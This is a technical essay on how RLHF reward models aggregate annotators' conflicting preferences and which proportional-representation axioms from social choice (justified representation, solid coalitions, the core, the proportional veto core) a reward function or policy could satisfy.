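# Proportionality axioms from social choice in reward learning from human feedback

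## How reward learning counts annotators' judgments

Reward learning is a step in training language models. People called annotators compare answers that a model has written, and an algorithm uses their judgments to assign every possible answer a single number, the reward, which later training pushes the model to maximise. Annotators often disagree, and on contested questions this may be because their values differ rather than because some of them made mistakes. A single number per answer cannot match all of their views, so fitting a reward function to their judgments combines conflicting preferences into a collective one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this problem belongs largely to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions.

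Proportionality is voting theory's standard for groups that keep losing under majority rule. It requires that a third of the voters control about a third of the outcome. Parliaments meet this standard by dividing up seats, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of seats. It is far from clear which proportional guarantees a single reward function can give, and which require a model that randomises among answers, several reward functions, or a list of answers.

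### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward learning for language models happens inside reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score answers the language model generates, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In early 2023, RLHF drew most of the interest in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on text. Lambert now treats RLHF as the component of post-training that handles style and preferences too subtle to write down, alongside others such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Annotators' disagreements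 matter most in RLHF, because questions of tone or political balance have no checkable answer.

Reward learning starts from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one. Some developers collect rankings and split them into pairs. OpenAI, for example, has shown its labellers four to nine responses per prompt (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*). Each ranking then gives 6 to 36 comparisons. $P(y \succ z)$ denotes the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$.

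To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards mean an even split, a gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent prefer the better response, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If $y^+$ is the response an annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they passed over, the algorithm minimises

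$$\sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

over all comparisons in the data. Under the model's assumptions, a 65 to 35 split between two responses is what noise around one shared scale looks like. The same split could equally come from two camps that will never agree, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two cases.

The last step trains the policy, the rule $\pi$ that gives each response a probability. Developers rarely maximise reward alone, because a model that drifts too far from its starting point can degrade. They subtract a penalty for leaving the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), whose *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* surveys this literature, the objective for one prompt is

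$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty weak.

This problem has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution at all. Define

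$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is $\pi^*$ itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where $\beta$ stands for the reciprocal of the quantity here. In words, training multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential function of its reward. As $\beta$ grows, the highest-reward response takes all the probability, provided the base model could produce it in the first place.

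### Why the fitted reward ranks by Borda score

Suppose 200 annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. A might be an answer that takes a side on a disputed law, B a survey of the arguments and C a refusal to discuss it. Of the annotators, 130 rank A first, B second and C last; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 35 rank them C, B, A. The full list of rankings is called the profile. The 70 annotators in the two smaller groups disagree about which response is best but agree that A is worst. Overall, 65 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 65 per cent prefer A to C, and 82.5 per cent prefer B to C.

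No set of Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces these figures. A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have equal rewards, yet B beats C by a wide margin. The fit has to compromise, and the compromise follows a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda rule, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, scores a response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. Let $D(z)$ be the probability that response $z$ turns up in a comparison, and count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. Then

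$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\, P(y \succ z).$$

Suppose the data are unlimited and the reward of each response can take any value. The average loss is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Differentiating with respect to the reward of one response $y$, and using $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

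At the minimum this is zero for every $y$ that appears in the comparisons, so

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

With the fitted rewards held fixed, the right-hand side is a strictly increasing function of the single number $r(y)$, and this function is the same for every response. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another if and only if it has a higher reward, which completes the proof.

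According to Halpern and colleagues, the central identity goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They add a small penalty on large rewards, because without one the loss may have no finite minimum (if everyone prefers $y$ to every other response, the reward for $y$ can grow without limit). The Borda equivalence also makes a more serious assumption, that each response can have its own reward. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it may not reproduce the Borda ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

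With every pair compared equally often, Borda points are a matter of counting preferences. A collects 130 from its contest with B and 130 from its contest with C, for 260. B collects 70 and 165, for 235. C collects 70 and 35, for 105. Setting C's reward at zero, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 1.125 and B about 0.945. It gets every pair wrong by roughly ten points and gets each response's average win rate exactly right:

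| Pair | Share of annotators who prefer the first | Probability under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 54.5% |
| A over C | 65% | 75.5% |
| B over C | 82.5% | 72.0% |

Because A has the highest reward, a policy that maximises reward always answers A.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability, so that a response no subgroup strongly opposes can beat one with narrower majority support. B is such a response, since nobody ranks it last, but it still loses. If the remaining annotators stayed evenly split between the other two rankings, B would overtake A once the A-first camp fell below 60 per cent. Opponents of A would therefore get their compromise every time if they made up 41 per cent of annotators, and never if they made up 39 per cent. This gives large minorities some protection, but the protection depends on passing a threshold and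 is not proportional to their size.

The result can also change easily for reasons that have little to do with what people want. If 26 of the 35 annotators who rank C first claimed to rank B first instead, B would reach 261 points and win, which all 26 would prefer to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that annotators can have an incentive to misreport. The result depends, too, on which responses are compared. If C made up more than about 46 per cent of the responses drawn for comparison, B's large margin over C would count enough to give B the top reward, even though no annotator had changed their mind. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) make this dependence on the sampled responses one of their main objections to learned rewards.

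Developers also usually pool comparisons without recording who made them, so the annotator's identity becomes what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, a factor that shaped the judgment but is not an input to the reward model. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

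Pairwise shares can omit more than annotators' names. A different set of 200 annotators could produce the same pairwise shares as the original example: 95 rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, A, C; 35 rank B, C, A; and 35 rank C, A, B. Only 35 of them rank A last, compared with 70 in the original. A method that uses only pairwise shares must treat the two populations alike, so it cannot guarantee any property that depends on how many people rank A last. Most of the alignment methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues take only those shares as input.

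### Majority labels and Nash learning

Developers who do collect several judgments of the same pair often keep only the majority verdict and discard the split as noise. This changes the voting rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels ranks responses by the number of rivals each one defeats by majority, which is Copeland's rule. In the 200-annotator example, A has two wins, B one and C none. This gives the same order as Borda's rule, but the 35 per cent who prefer B to A now carry no more weight than 1 per cent would.

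Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first when there is one. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in a head-to-head comparison, as A is here. The Borda rule does not always put it first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people choose a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. A majority prefers blue to either other colour, but red wins on Borda points, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2. They generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with standard RLHF. The model answered red almost every time, but switched to blue when they removed green from the options.

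Xiao and colleagues think such failures matter less in practice than they seem to. Labelling is expensive, so typically only one annotator judges each pair of responses, and each recorded share is 0 or 1. The ordinary fit and the majority-label fit are then the same, and the reward model does put a Condorcet winner first. However, this is the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, and the theorem does not establish whether one label per pair accurately represents the annotators' judgments. In the 200-annotator example, if three annotators drawn at random each judged a different pair, A would win both of its comparisons only about 42 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

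A different approach drops the reward function. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, developers train a preference model that takes two responses at once and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

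where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. In practice the policy trains against versions of itself, and a penalty keeps it near the base model, much as in RLHF.

Without the penalty, and for a fixed prompt with finitely many responses, the solution is a maximal lottery from social choice theory. A lottery is a probability distribution over responses, and it is maximal if no other lottery has a positive expected margin over it, where the margin of $y$ over $z$ is $P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the equivalence, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) restates it alongside the Borda result as one of the two standard links between alignment methods and voting rules.

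The Nash solution is a lottery over responses, but when a Condorcet winner exists it gives that response probability one, leaving no room for minorities who prefer another. Munos and colleagues conclude that the Nash solution better reflects diverse preferences, based on an example with three equally common types of people. In that example it gives each of three responses a probability of one third, while a slight tilt in the population would make reward maximisation settle on a single response. The lottery mixes there because the majority preferences form a cycle, with the first response preferred to the third, the third to the second and the second to the first, so every response loses to another. In the 200-annotator example, A has a margin of 0.3 over both B and C, so a lottery that gives those two a combined probability of $q$ loses to A by $0.3q$ on average. Only $q = 0$ avoids a loss,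 so the Nash solution chooses A with certainty.

### What 35 per cent could be owed

Reward maximisation, Nash learning and Copeland's rule all select A every time, so the choice between them makes no difference to the 70 annotators who rank A last. Much of the argument between supporters of the first two methods is about which one treats majorities properly. A weak enough $\beta$ would leave B and C some probability, but the amount depends on the base model and the reward gaps, and no rule ties it to the size of the group.

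The 70 may not have a grievance. They are a minority, they do not agree on an alternative, and if the model may give only one answer, it is unclear what a 35 per cent share of it would mean, though it might mean a veto over the worst answer. A share is easier to define when there is more than one thing to divide. A deployed model answers the same question many times, so groups could share the probability it assigns to different answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) suggests that on a controversial question fairness may count against always giving the same answer. It also points to voting rules that select several answers at once, which a model could present together. A group could also receive its share in the reward function's ranking below the top response, across the thousands of prompts the function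 covers, or through one of several reward functions if developers trained more than one. This leaves open what a group of 35 per cent is owed and where in the pipeline it could receive it.

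## The committee-voting axioms, and what counts as a seat in reward learning

Voting theorists have defined precisely what a minority deserves, but mostly for elections with several seats. In the best-studied kind, each of $n$ voters approves any number of candidates, and a voting rule picks a committee $W$ of $k$ winners. $A_i$ is the set of candidates that voter $i$ approves. There is one seat for every $n/k$ voters, a number called the Hare quota. The definitions differ on which groups of that size have a claim to a seat and on what satisfies the claim.

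### Justified representation

In an example from Lackner and Skowron's *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), 100 voters fill ten seats, so the quota is 10. The voters fall into five camps, and each voter approves all of their camp's candidates and no others.

| Camp | Voters | Candidates | Seats under approval counting | Seats in a committee that barely meets JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
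| 1 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Simple approval counting elects the ten candidates with the most approvals. Camp 1's candidates have 60 each and no other candidate has more than 20, so camp 1 takes every seat. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed an axiom that rules this out. A committee satisfies justified representation (JR) if there is no group of voters $S$ with

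$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i\in S} A_i \neq \emptyset, \qquad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

Justified representation (JR) requires that if a quota of voters all approve some candidate, at least one of those voters approves a winner. Camps 2 and 3 each contain a quota of voters who approve the same candidate, but no one in either camp approves a winner, so approval counting fails JR.

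JR is a weak requirement. The last column of the table gives seven of the ten seats to camps with a tenth of the voters between them, and it still passes. Two stronger axioms scale the claim with the size of the group. A group $S$ is $\ell$-cohesive if

$$|S| \ge \ell\cdot\frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \Big|\bigcap_{i\in S} A_i\Big| \ge \ell,$$

so it is large enough for $\ell$ seats and agrees on enough candidates to fill them. For every $\ell$ and every $\ell$-cohesive group $S$, the two axioms require the following:

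- Proportional justified representation (PJR): $\big|W \cap \bigcup_{i\in S} A_i\big| \ge \ell$, so the members between them approve at least $\ell$ winners.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): $|A_i \cap W| \ge \ell$ for some $i \in S$, so at least one member approves $\ell$ winners.

Either axiom guarantees six seats to camp 1, two to camp 2 and one to camp 3, and leaves the tenth seat open.

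A committee can satisfy PJR but not EJR when groups' approvals overlap. Suppose three equal groups fill three seats. Each group approves a candidate of its own, and all three groups also approve $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. Electing the three groups' own candidates satisfies PJR because the voters together approve three winners. EJR rules this committee out because each voter approves only one winner. Electing $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ would give every voter three approved winners.

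EJR protects only one member of a group. Lackner and Skowron show that a guarantee to every member can be impossible to meet, using an election with twelve voters, three seats and four candidates. Each candidate has exactly the quota of four supporters, two of whom approve nobody else. Representing every member of every such group would take four seats. EJR still helps other members of the group. Without the member who approves $\ell$ winners, the group is still at least $(\ell-1)$-cohesive, so another member must approve at least $\ell-1$, and so on. Group members therefore approve at least $(\ell-1)/2$ winners on average.

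### Solid coalitions and the core

The philosopher Michael Dummett gave the corresponding axiom for ranked ballots in 1984. A group $S$ forms a solid coalition for a set of candidates $C'$ if every member ranks everyone in $C'$ above everyone outside it, in whatever order. Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) requires that, whenever $|S| \ge \ell\cdot n/k$,

$$|C' \cap W| \ge \min(\ell, |C'|).$$

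*The Expanding Approvals Rule* (Aziz and Lee, 2017) gives an example with nine voters and three seats. Three voters rank the same four candidates on top, but each has a different favourite. The other six put $e_1$ and $e_2$ in their top two places. PSC requires the committee to contain $e_1$, $e_2$ and one of the four, so the smaller group gets its seat without having to agree on a favourite.

The core, which comes from cooperative game theory, drops the requirement that a group agree on particular candidates. A coalition $S$ is entitled to a set of candidates $T$ if $|S| \ge |T|\cdot n/k$. It blocks the committee $W$ if it is entitled to some $T$ in which every member approves more candidates than in $W$. A committee is in the core if no coalition blocks it.

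Every core committee satisfies EJR. If an $\ell$-cohesive group had no member with $\ell$ approved winners, the group could afford $\ell$ candidates that all its members approve, and everyone in it would gain. EJR implies PJR, since one member's $\ell$ winners count towards the group's total, and PJR with $\ell = 1$ is JR. Full justified representation (FJR) lies between the core and EJR. It covers any group that can afford a set $T$ in which each member approves at least $\beta$ candidates, and requires some member to have $\beta$ winners. The chain of implications is

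$$\text{core} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{FJR} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{EJR} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{PJR} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{JR}.$$

PSC is defined for strict rankings rather than approval ballots, but Aziz and Lee extended it to rankings with ties. Brill and Peters (2023) note in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* that the extended version is the same as PJR on approval ballots.

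### Which rules meet the axioms

Proportional approval voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, satisfies EJR. It picks the committee with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{|A_i\cap W|}\Big),$$

so each further winner adds less to a voter's score. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an $\ell$-cohesive group has no member with $\ell$ approved winners. Some candidate whom they all approve must then be missing from the committee, and adding that candidate raises the score by at least $|S|/\ell \ge n/k$. The committee now has one member too many. A voter with $j$ approved winners loses $1/j$ for each of those $j$ winners removed, or 1 in total, so the losses from removing each member in turn sum to at most $n$. The cheapest removal therefore costs at most $n/(k+1)$, which is less than the gain, and the original committee did not have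 the highest score after all.

The method of equal shares also satisfies EJR, and it runs in polynomial time, whereas computing a PAV committee is NP-hard. It gives each voter the same budget and sets the price of a candidate equal to the combined budgets of one quota of voters. It then repeatedly buys the candidate whose supporters can cover the price with the smallest payment per head. In the election with five camps, it buys six candidates for camp 1, two for camp 2 and one for camp 3. It then stops with one seat unfilled, because a candidate costs ten voters' budgets and camp 4 has only eight. PAV gives that seat to camp 1.

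Equal shares and PAV can divide seats differently because they use different notions of a fair share. Lackner and Skowron describe an election with six voters and twelve seats. Three voters approve the same three candidates, plus one candidate each that nobody else approves. The other three voters each approve three candidates that nobody else approves. Equal shares gives each half of the voters six seats. PAV gives every voter three approved winners, so the half with shared candidates gets only three of the twelve seats. In reward learning, a PAV-style objective could likewise give annotators with overlapping tastes less influence than their share of the annotator pool.

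For ranked ballots, the single transferable vote and Aziz and Lee's expanding approvals rule satisfy proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC). The expanding approvals rule first counts only each voter's first choice as an approval, then the top two choices, then the top three, and so on. Whenever the voters who approve a candidate have a quota of voting weight left, the rule can elect that candidate and use up a quota of their weight.

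Until this year nobody knew whether the core could be empty. PAV does not always elect a committee in the core. Suppose four voters fill eight seats. Two of them both approve $c_1$ and $c_2$, and each also approves a different third candidate. The other two voters approve the same six other candidates. PAV can elect $c_1$, $c_2$ and those six. But the first two voters are half the electorate, so they are entitled to four seats, which they could fill with $c_1$, $c_2$ and their two third candidates. Each would then have three approved winners instead of two. In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) still described existence as a central open question, and settled it only for elections with at most seven distinct ballots.

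*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, September 2026) proves that every approval election has a committee in the core. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof, and a version for the Hare quota has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. In the argument, each voter gets one unit of money, pays only for winners they approve, and keeps a reserve at least as large as any single payment. Suppose no winner receives more than a quota, and the supporters of each loser have less than a quota in reserve. Then no coalition $S$ can block with a set $T$. If each member kept paying for the winners in $T$ as before and offered their whole reserve to every new candidate in $T$ they approve, each would offer at least one unit, or $|S|$ in total, because each gains more candidates than they lose and no old payment exceeds the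 reserve. But the candidates in $T$ would receive less than $|T|$ quotas in total, so the coalition could not have afforded $T$.

Becker and colleagues find such a committee by maximising a modified PAV score that favours evenly spread payments. A local search does this in polynomial time. They also report an earlier result that PAV, with suitable tie-breaking, satisfies the core for up to eight seats, which would be enough for a short list of answers.

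### What could serve as a seat

Most of this translates easily into reward learning, with annotators as the voters and responses as the candidates. The committee size $k$ is harder to translate because training a reward function does not fill a fixed number of seats. There are at least five ways to define $k$, and each gives a group of 35 per cent of annotators something different.

| What groups share | One seat | What 35 per cent could claim |
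|---|---|---|
| A ranking | A place near the top of the reward function's order | Three of the top ten places |
| Prompts | The top response to one prompt | Their preferred response on 350 of 1,000 prompts |
| Probability | A portion of the policy's probability | A probability of 0.35 |
| Reward functions | One function in an ensemble | One of three functions |
| A slate | One response in a list shown to the user | One of three responses |

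A slate is closest to the original setting, and the existing theorems apply to it almost unchanged. When each prompt is a seat, it has its own list of candidates, and an annotator may be in the majority on one prompt and the minority on the next. A ranking has no fixed committee size, since a reader could stop at any place. If developers share out reward functions, the candidates are whole rankings, which need their own version of PSC. Probability can be divided arbitrarily finely, which changes what can be proved. The existence of the core for fractional committees, whose seats can be split, follows from a fixed-point argument that the economist Duncan Foley published in 1970, but it was not proved for whole seats until 2026. A claim that a training method is proportional therefore means little unless it specifies what is being divided.

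### The one-seat collapse

If the seat is the top response to a single prompt, then $k = 1$ and the quota $n/k$ is $n$, the whole population. Only a group containing every annotator can then have a claim, and every axiom in the chain from the core down to JR reduces to the same condition: if all annotators approve some response, at least one of them must approve the winner. *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example with four voters and four candidates. All four voters approve $c_1$, three approve $c_2$, two approve $c_3$ and one approves $c_4$. Electing $c_4$ satisfies JR, EJR and FJR, although three of the four voters do not approve it and all four approve $c_1$. Aziz and colleagues had already pointed out that JR with one seat is weaker than unanimity, which requires picking a candidate whom everyone approves when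 there is one.

PSC with the Hare quota does slightly better. If everyone puts the same set of responses on top, the winner must come from that set. In the 200-annotator example, the only set that all 200 put on top is the full set of three, so PSC allows any of them to win, even C, although 82.5 per cent of annotators prefer B to C. It therefore means almost nothing to say that a single reward function satisfies JR when the claim is about the top response to one prompt.

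Some voting theorists prefer the Droop quota, which is just over $n/(k+1)$. With one seat, this is just over half the voters, and Aziz and Lee note that PSC then becomes the majority principle: if a majority ranks the same set of candidates above all others, the winner must come from that set. In the example, A must win because 130 of the 200 annotators rank it first. Moving from the Hare quota to the Droop quota therefore changes the axiom from almost no constraint to majority rule, but neither version guarantees the other 70 annotators anything. They reach the Droop quota once there are two seats and the Hare quota once there are three. A group can still influence the choice of a single response if it has veto power in proportion to its size, as in the proportional veto core.

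### Comparisons and open-ended responses

Even when there are several seats, RLHF data do not fit the axioms, which assume approvals rather than comparisons. An annotator who prefers one response to another may approve of both or neither. In the 200-annotator example with a quota of 66.7, suppose annotators approve only their first choice. The 70 who rank A last then split into two groups of 35, each too small to be entitled to a seat. If they instead approve everything they rank above A, all 70 approve both B and C and are entitled to a seat. Their rankings are consistent with both assumptions, so the rankings alone can't determine whether the 70 are entitled to a seat.

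Axioms for rankings apply at every cut-off, so there is no need to choose one. *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation* (Kalayci and Kempe, 2026) studies one such axiom, which Brill and Peters introduced. Suppose a group is large enough for $\ell$ seats and its members all have the same $\ell$ candidates in their top $\rho$. Then at least $\ell$ winners must each be in some member's top $\rho$, and this must hold for every $\rho$. The expanding approvals rule satisfies this axiom. But checking it requires full rankings of a common list, which pooled pairwise comparisons do not provide. Pairwise shares do not even determine the size of a solid coalition, since two populations with the same shares can differ in how many people rank A last.

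Reward learning also has no fixed list of candidates. Kalayci and Kempe assume a finite set, as committee voting generally does, but a language model can produce an unlimited number of responses. Conitzer and colleagues consider treating all possible responses as the alternatives and letting annotators write the one they prefer, but most current methods compare a few responses sampled from the model. Under JR, a group deserves a seat only if all its members approve of the same candidate on the list, so a group has no claim to a seat if its view is missing from the sampled responses.

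Unlimited responses make cohesion easier in one respect, because a group that likes one answer will usually like ten paraphrases of it, and so agrees on as many candidates as its size entitles it to. Its $\ell$ seats may then go to near-copies. This is harmless when seats are shares of probability, but it wastes places when the seats make up a slate. Copies also make the mathematics easier. Becker and colleagues cite a result that PAV satisfies the core whenever every candidate has at least $k$ copies.

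Exact agreement is still likely to be uncommon. Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA–Based Committee Scoring Rules*, cite evidence that solid coalitions are rare in real elections, and conclude that we learn little about typical cases from axioms based on them. Brill and Peters proposed stronger axioms partly for this reason. Their EJR+ applies to any group of $\ell$ quotas of voters who all approve the same unelected candidate, and requires at least one voter in the group to approve $\ell$ winners. PAV and equal shares both satisfy EJR+. Checking whether a given committee satisfies it is easy, whereas checking EJR is computationally hard. EJR+'s weaker condition on agreement seems more realistic for open-ended text.

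### Questions of value and questions of fact

Conitzer and colleagues made much of the case for using voting axioms in alignment. They argue that principled aggregation would include more people's views, win broader acceptance and give more accurate feedback on questions of truth. They propose, among other things, that several annotators rank the responses to each prompt and that developers combine the rankings before training. Dominik Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this would not protect minorities if developers combined the rankings for each prompt separately. If 60 per cent of annotators dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them, the majority wins on every prompt and the model learns never to use them. A proportional rule that tracked each annotator across prompts would favour emojis on about 40 per cent of prompts. Developers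 would need to record who made each judgment, and Peters does not assume that the proportionality would survive reward model fitting and the reinforcement learning that follows.

Emojis are a convenient example because no preference about them is wrong. Proportionality is much less attractive when a question has a right answer. Lackner and Skowron note that approval counting can be the better rule for choosing the finalists of a contest, where the aim is to find the best candidates. Similarly, suppose 200 annotators judge independently which of two dates is correct, and each has a 65 per cent chance of being right. The majority is then almost certain to be right, while a model that answered in proportion to their votes would give the wrong date about 35 per cent of the time. For such a question, the Bradley-Terry assumption that disagreement is noise is roughly true, and a developer should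 want to average the noise away.

Proportionality seems to be meant for disagreements of value, where a minority's judgment is not a mistake for the majority to correct. The axioms would then apply only to some disagreements, and someone has to decide which. Peters says that annotators' preferences mix judgments of quality with matters of taste and values, and leaves open what proportionality should mean for the mixture. Sorting prompts into the two kinds would help when annotators disagree about a date or the use of emojis, but it would help less with a question such as whether a government should make a vaccine compulsory. Annotators may disagree about both the vaccine's effects and the state's authority, and a comparison records only which answer they preferred.

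## Proportional veto: a guarantee that one best response can meet

A group too small to choose the winner could still have the right to reject some candidates. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller built a voting procedure on this idea. Each voter makes one proposal, the status quo joins the list, and each voter in turn strikes off the remaining option they like least. The last option left is nobody's worst. Three years later Hervé Moulin extended vetoes from individuals to groups, in proportion to their size, so that 35 per cent of the voters can reject about 35 per cent of the candidates. The candidates that no group can reject form the proportional veto core. The veto core, unlike the committee axioms, protects minorities even when there is only one seat, so it can apply to the top response to a single prompt.

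### Which responses a group can block

Suppose $n$ annotators rank $m$ responses. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, define the veto power of a group $T$ as

$$v(T) = \left\lceil \frac{m\,|T|}{n} \right\rceil - 1.$$

The subtraction keeps at least one response alive. If exactly a third of the annotators could veto one response in three, three such groups could reject everything. A group blocks a response $c$ if there are at least $m - v(T)$ responses that all its members prefer to $c$. By vetoing the rest, they could make sure of a winner they all like better. The core contains every response that no group blocks. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to use. If everyone in $T$ prefers every response in a set $B$ to $c$, then $T$ blocks $c$ when

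$$\frac{|T|}{n} + \frac{|B|}{m} > 1.$$

In the 200-annotator example, a group needs 67 members for one veto and 134 for two. The 70 annotators who rank A last have one veto, and they block A because they all prefer both B and C to it, even though they disagree about which of those two is better. The 165 who prefer B to C have two vetoes, so they need only one response that they all prefer to C, and B is enough to block it. The 130 who prefer A to B have only one veto, so they would need a second response that they all prefer to B. They don't have one, so B is the only response in the core.

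Members of a blocking group must prefer the same responses to $c$. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why with an example of two voters, one ranking the candidates A, B, C and the other ranking them C, B, A. Each voter alone can reject their last choice. If the two could also jointly reject B because each prefers another candidate to it, no candidate would be left.

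### Why at least one response always survives

Moulin proved that the core is never empty by giving a procedure, voting by veto tokens, that always ends on a core response. With 200 annotators and three responses, there are 67 copies of each response, 201 in total, and each annotator has one veto. The annotators take turns removing a copy of the remaining response they like least, so exactly one copy is left after 200 vetoes. If the 130 who rank A first vote before the others, they remove all 67 copies of C and then 63 copies of B. The other 70 remove all 67 copies of A, and the last three of them have to remove copies of B, which leaves one copy of B.

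The survivor is always in the core. Suppose instead that a group of $k$ annotators could block it. Members never remove a copy of a response they prefer to the survivor, because they can remove a copy of the survivor instead, so all $k$ vetoes remove copies of responses outside the group's preferred set. There are at most $v(T)$ such responses, including the survivor, with at most $67\,v(T)$ copies in total. A group needs 67 members for each veto, so this total is at most $k$. The group's vetoes would therefore remove all of these copies, including the last copy of the survivor, which contradicts its survival. The same counting argument applies to other values of $n$ and $m$, where every annotator gets the same number of vetoes, every response has the same number of copies, and the two totals differ by the greatest common divisor of $n$ and $m$.

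When the core has several members, the order of voting can decide which of them wins. A response is in the core exactly when some voting order elects it, according to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023). Ianovski and Kondratev propose veto by consumption, a rule that needs no voting order. Every annotator eats away at their own worst remaining response at the same speed, and the response that lasts longest wins. In the example, C disappears first and then A, when a seventh of B is left. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) extends the rule to candidates with unequal weights.

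Ianovski and Kondratev also show how to compute the whole core in polynomial time, by solving a maximum-flow problem for each response instead of checking every possible group. The core can't be made smaller in general, because Moulin showed that if vetoes depend only on group size and must always leave at least one response, they leave every response in the proportional veto core.

### A single reward function can comply

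The Bradley-Terry fit gives A the highest reward, so a policy that maximises this reward always picks A, which is outside the core. A reward function that scores B at 1 and the other two responses at 0 would lead the policy to pick B, which is in the core. Every prompt has at least one core response, so a single reward function can give a core response the highest reward on every prompt, without randomisation. However, the guarantee covers only the top response, and a KL penalty that kept the policy near the base model would leave A some probability.

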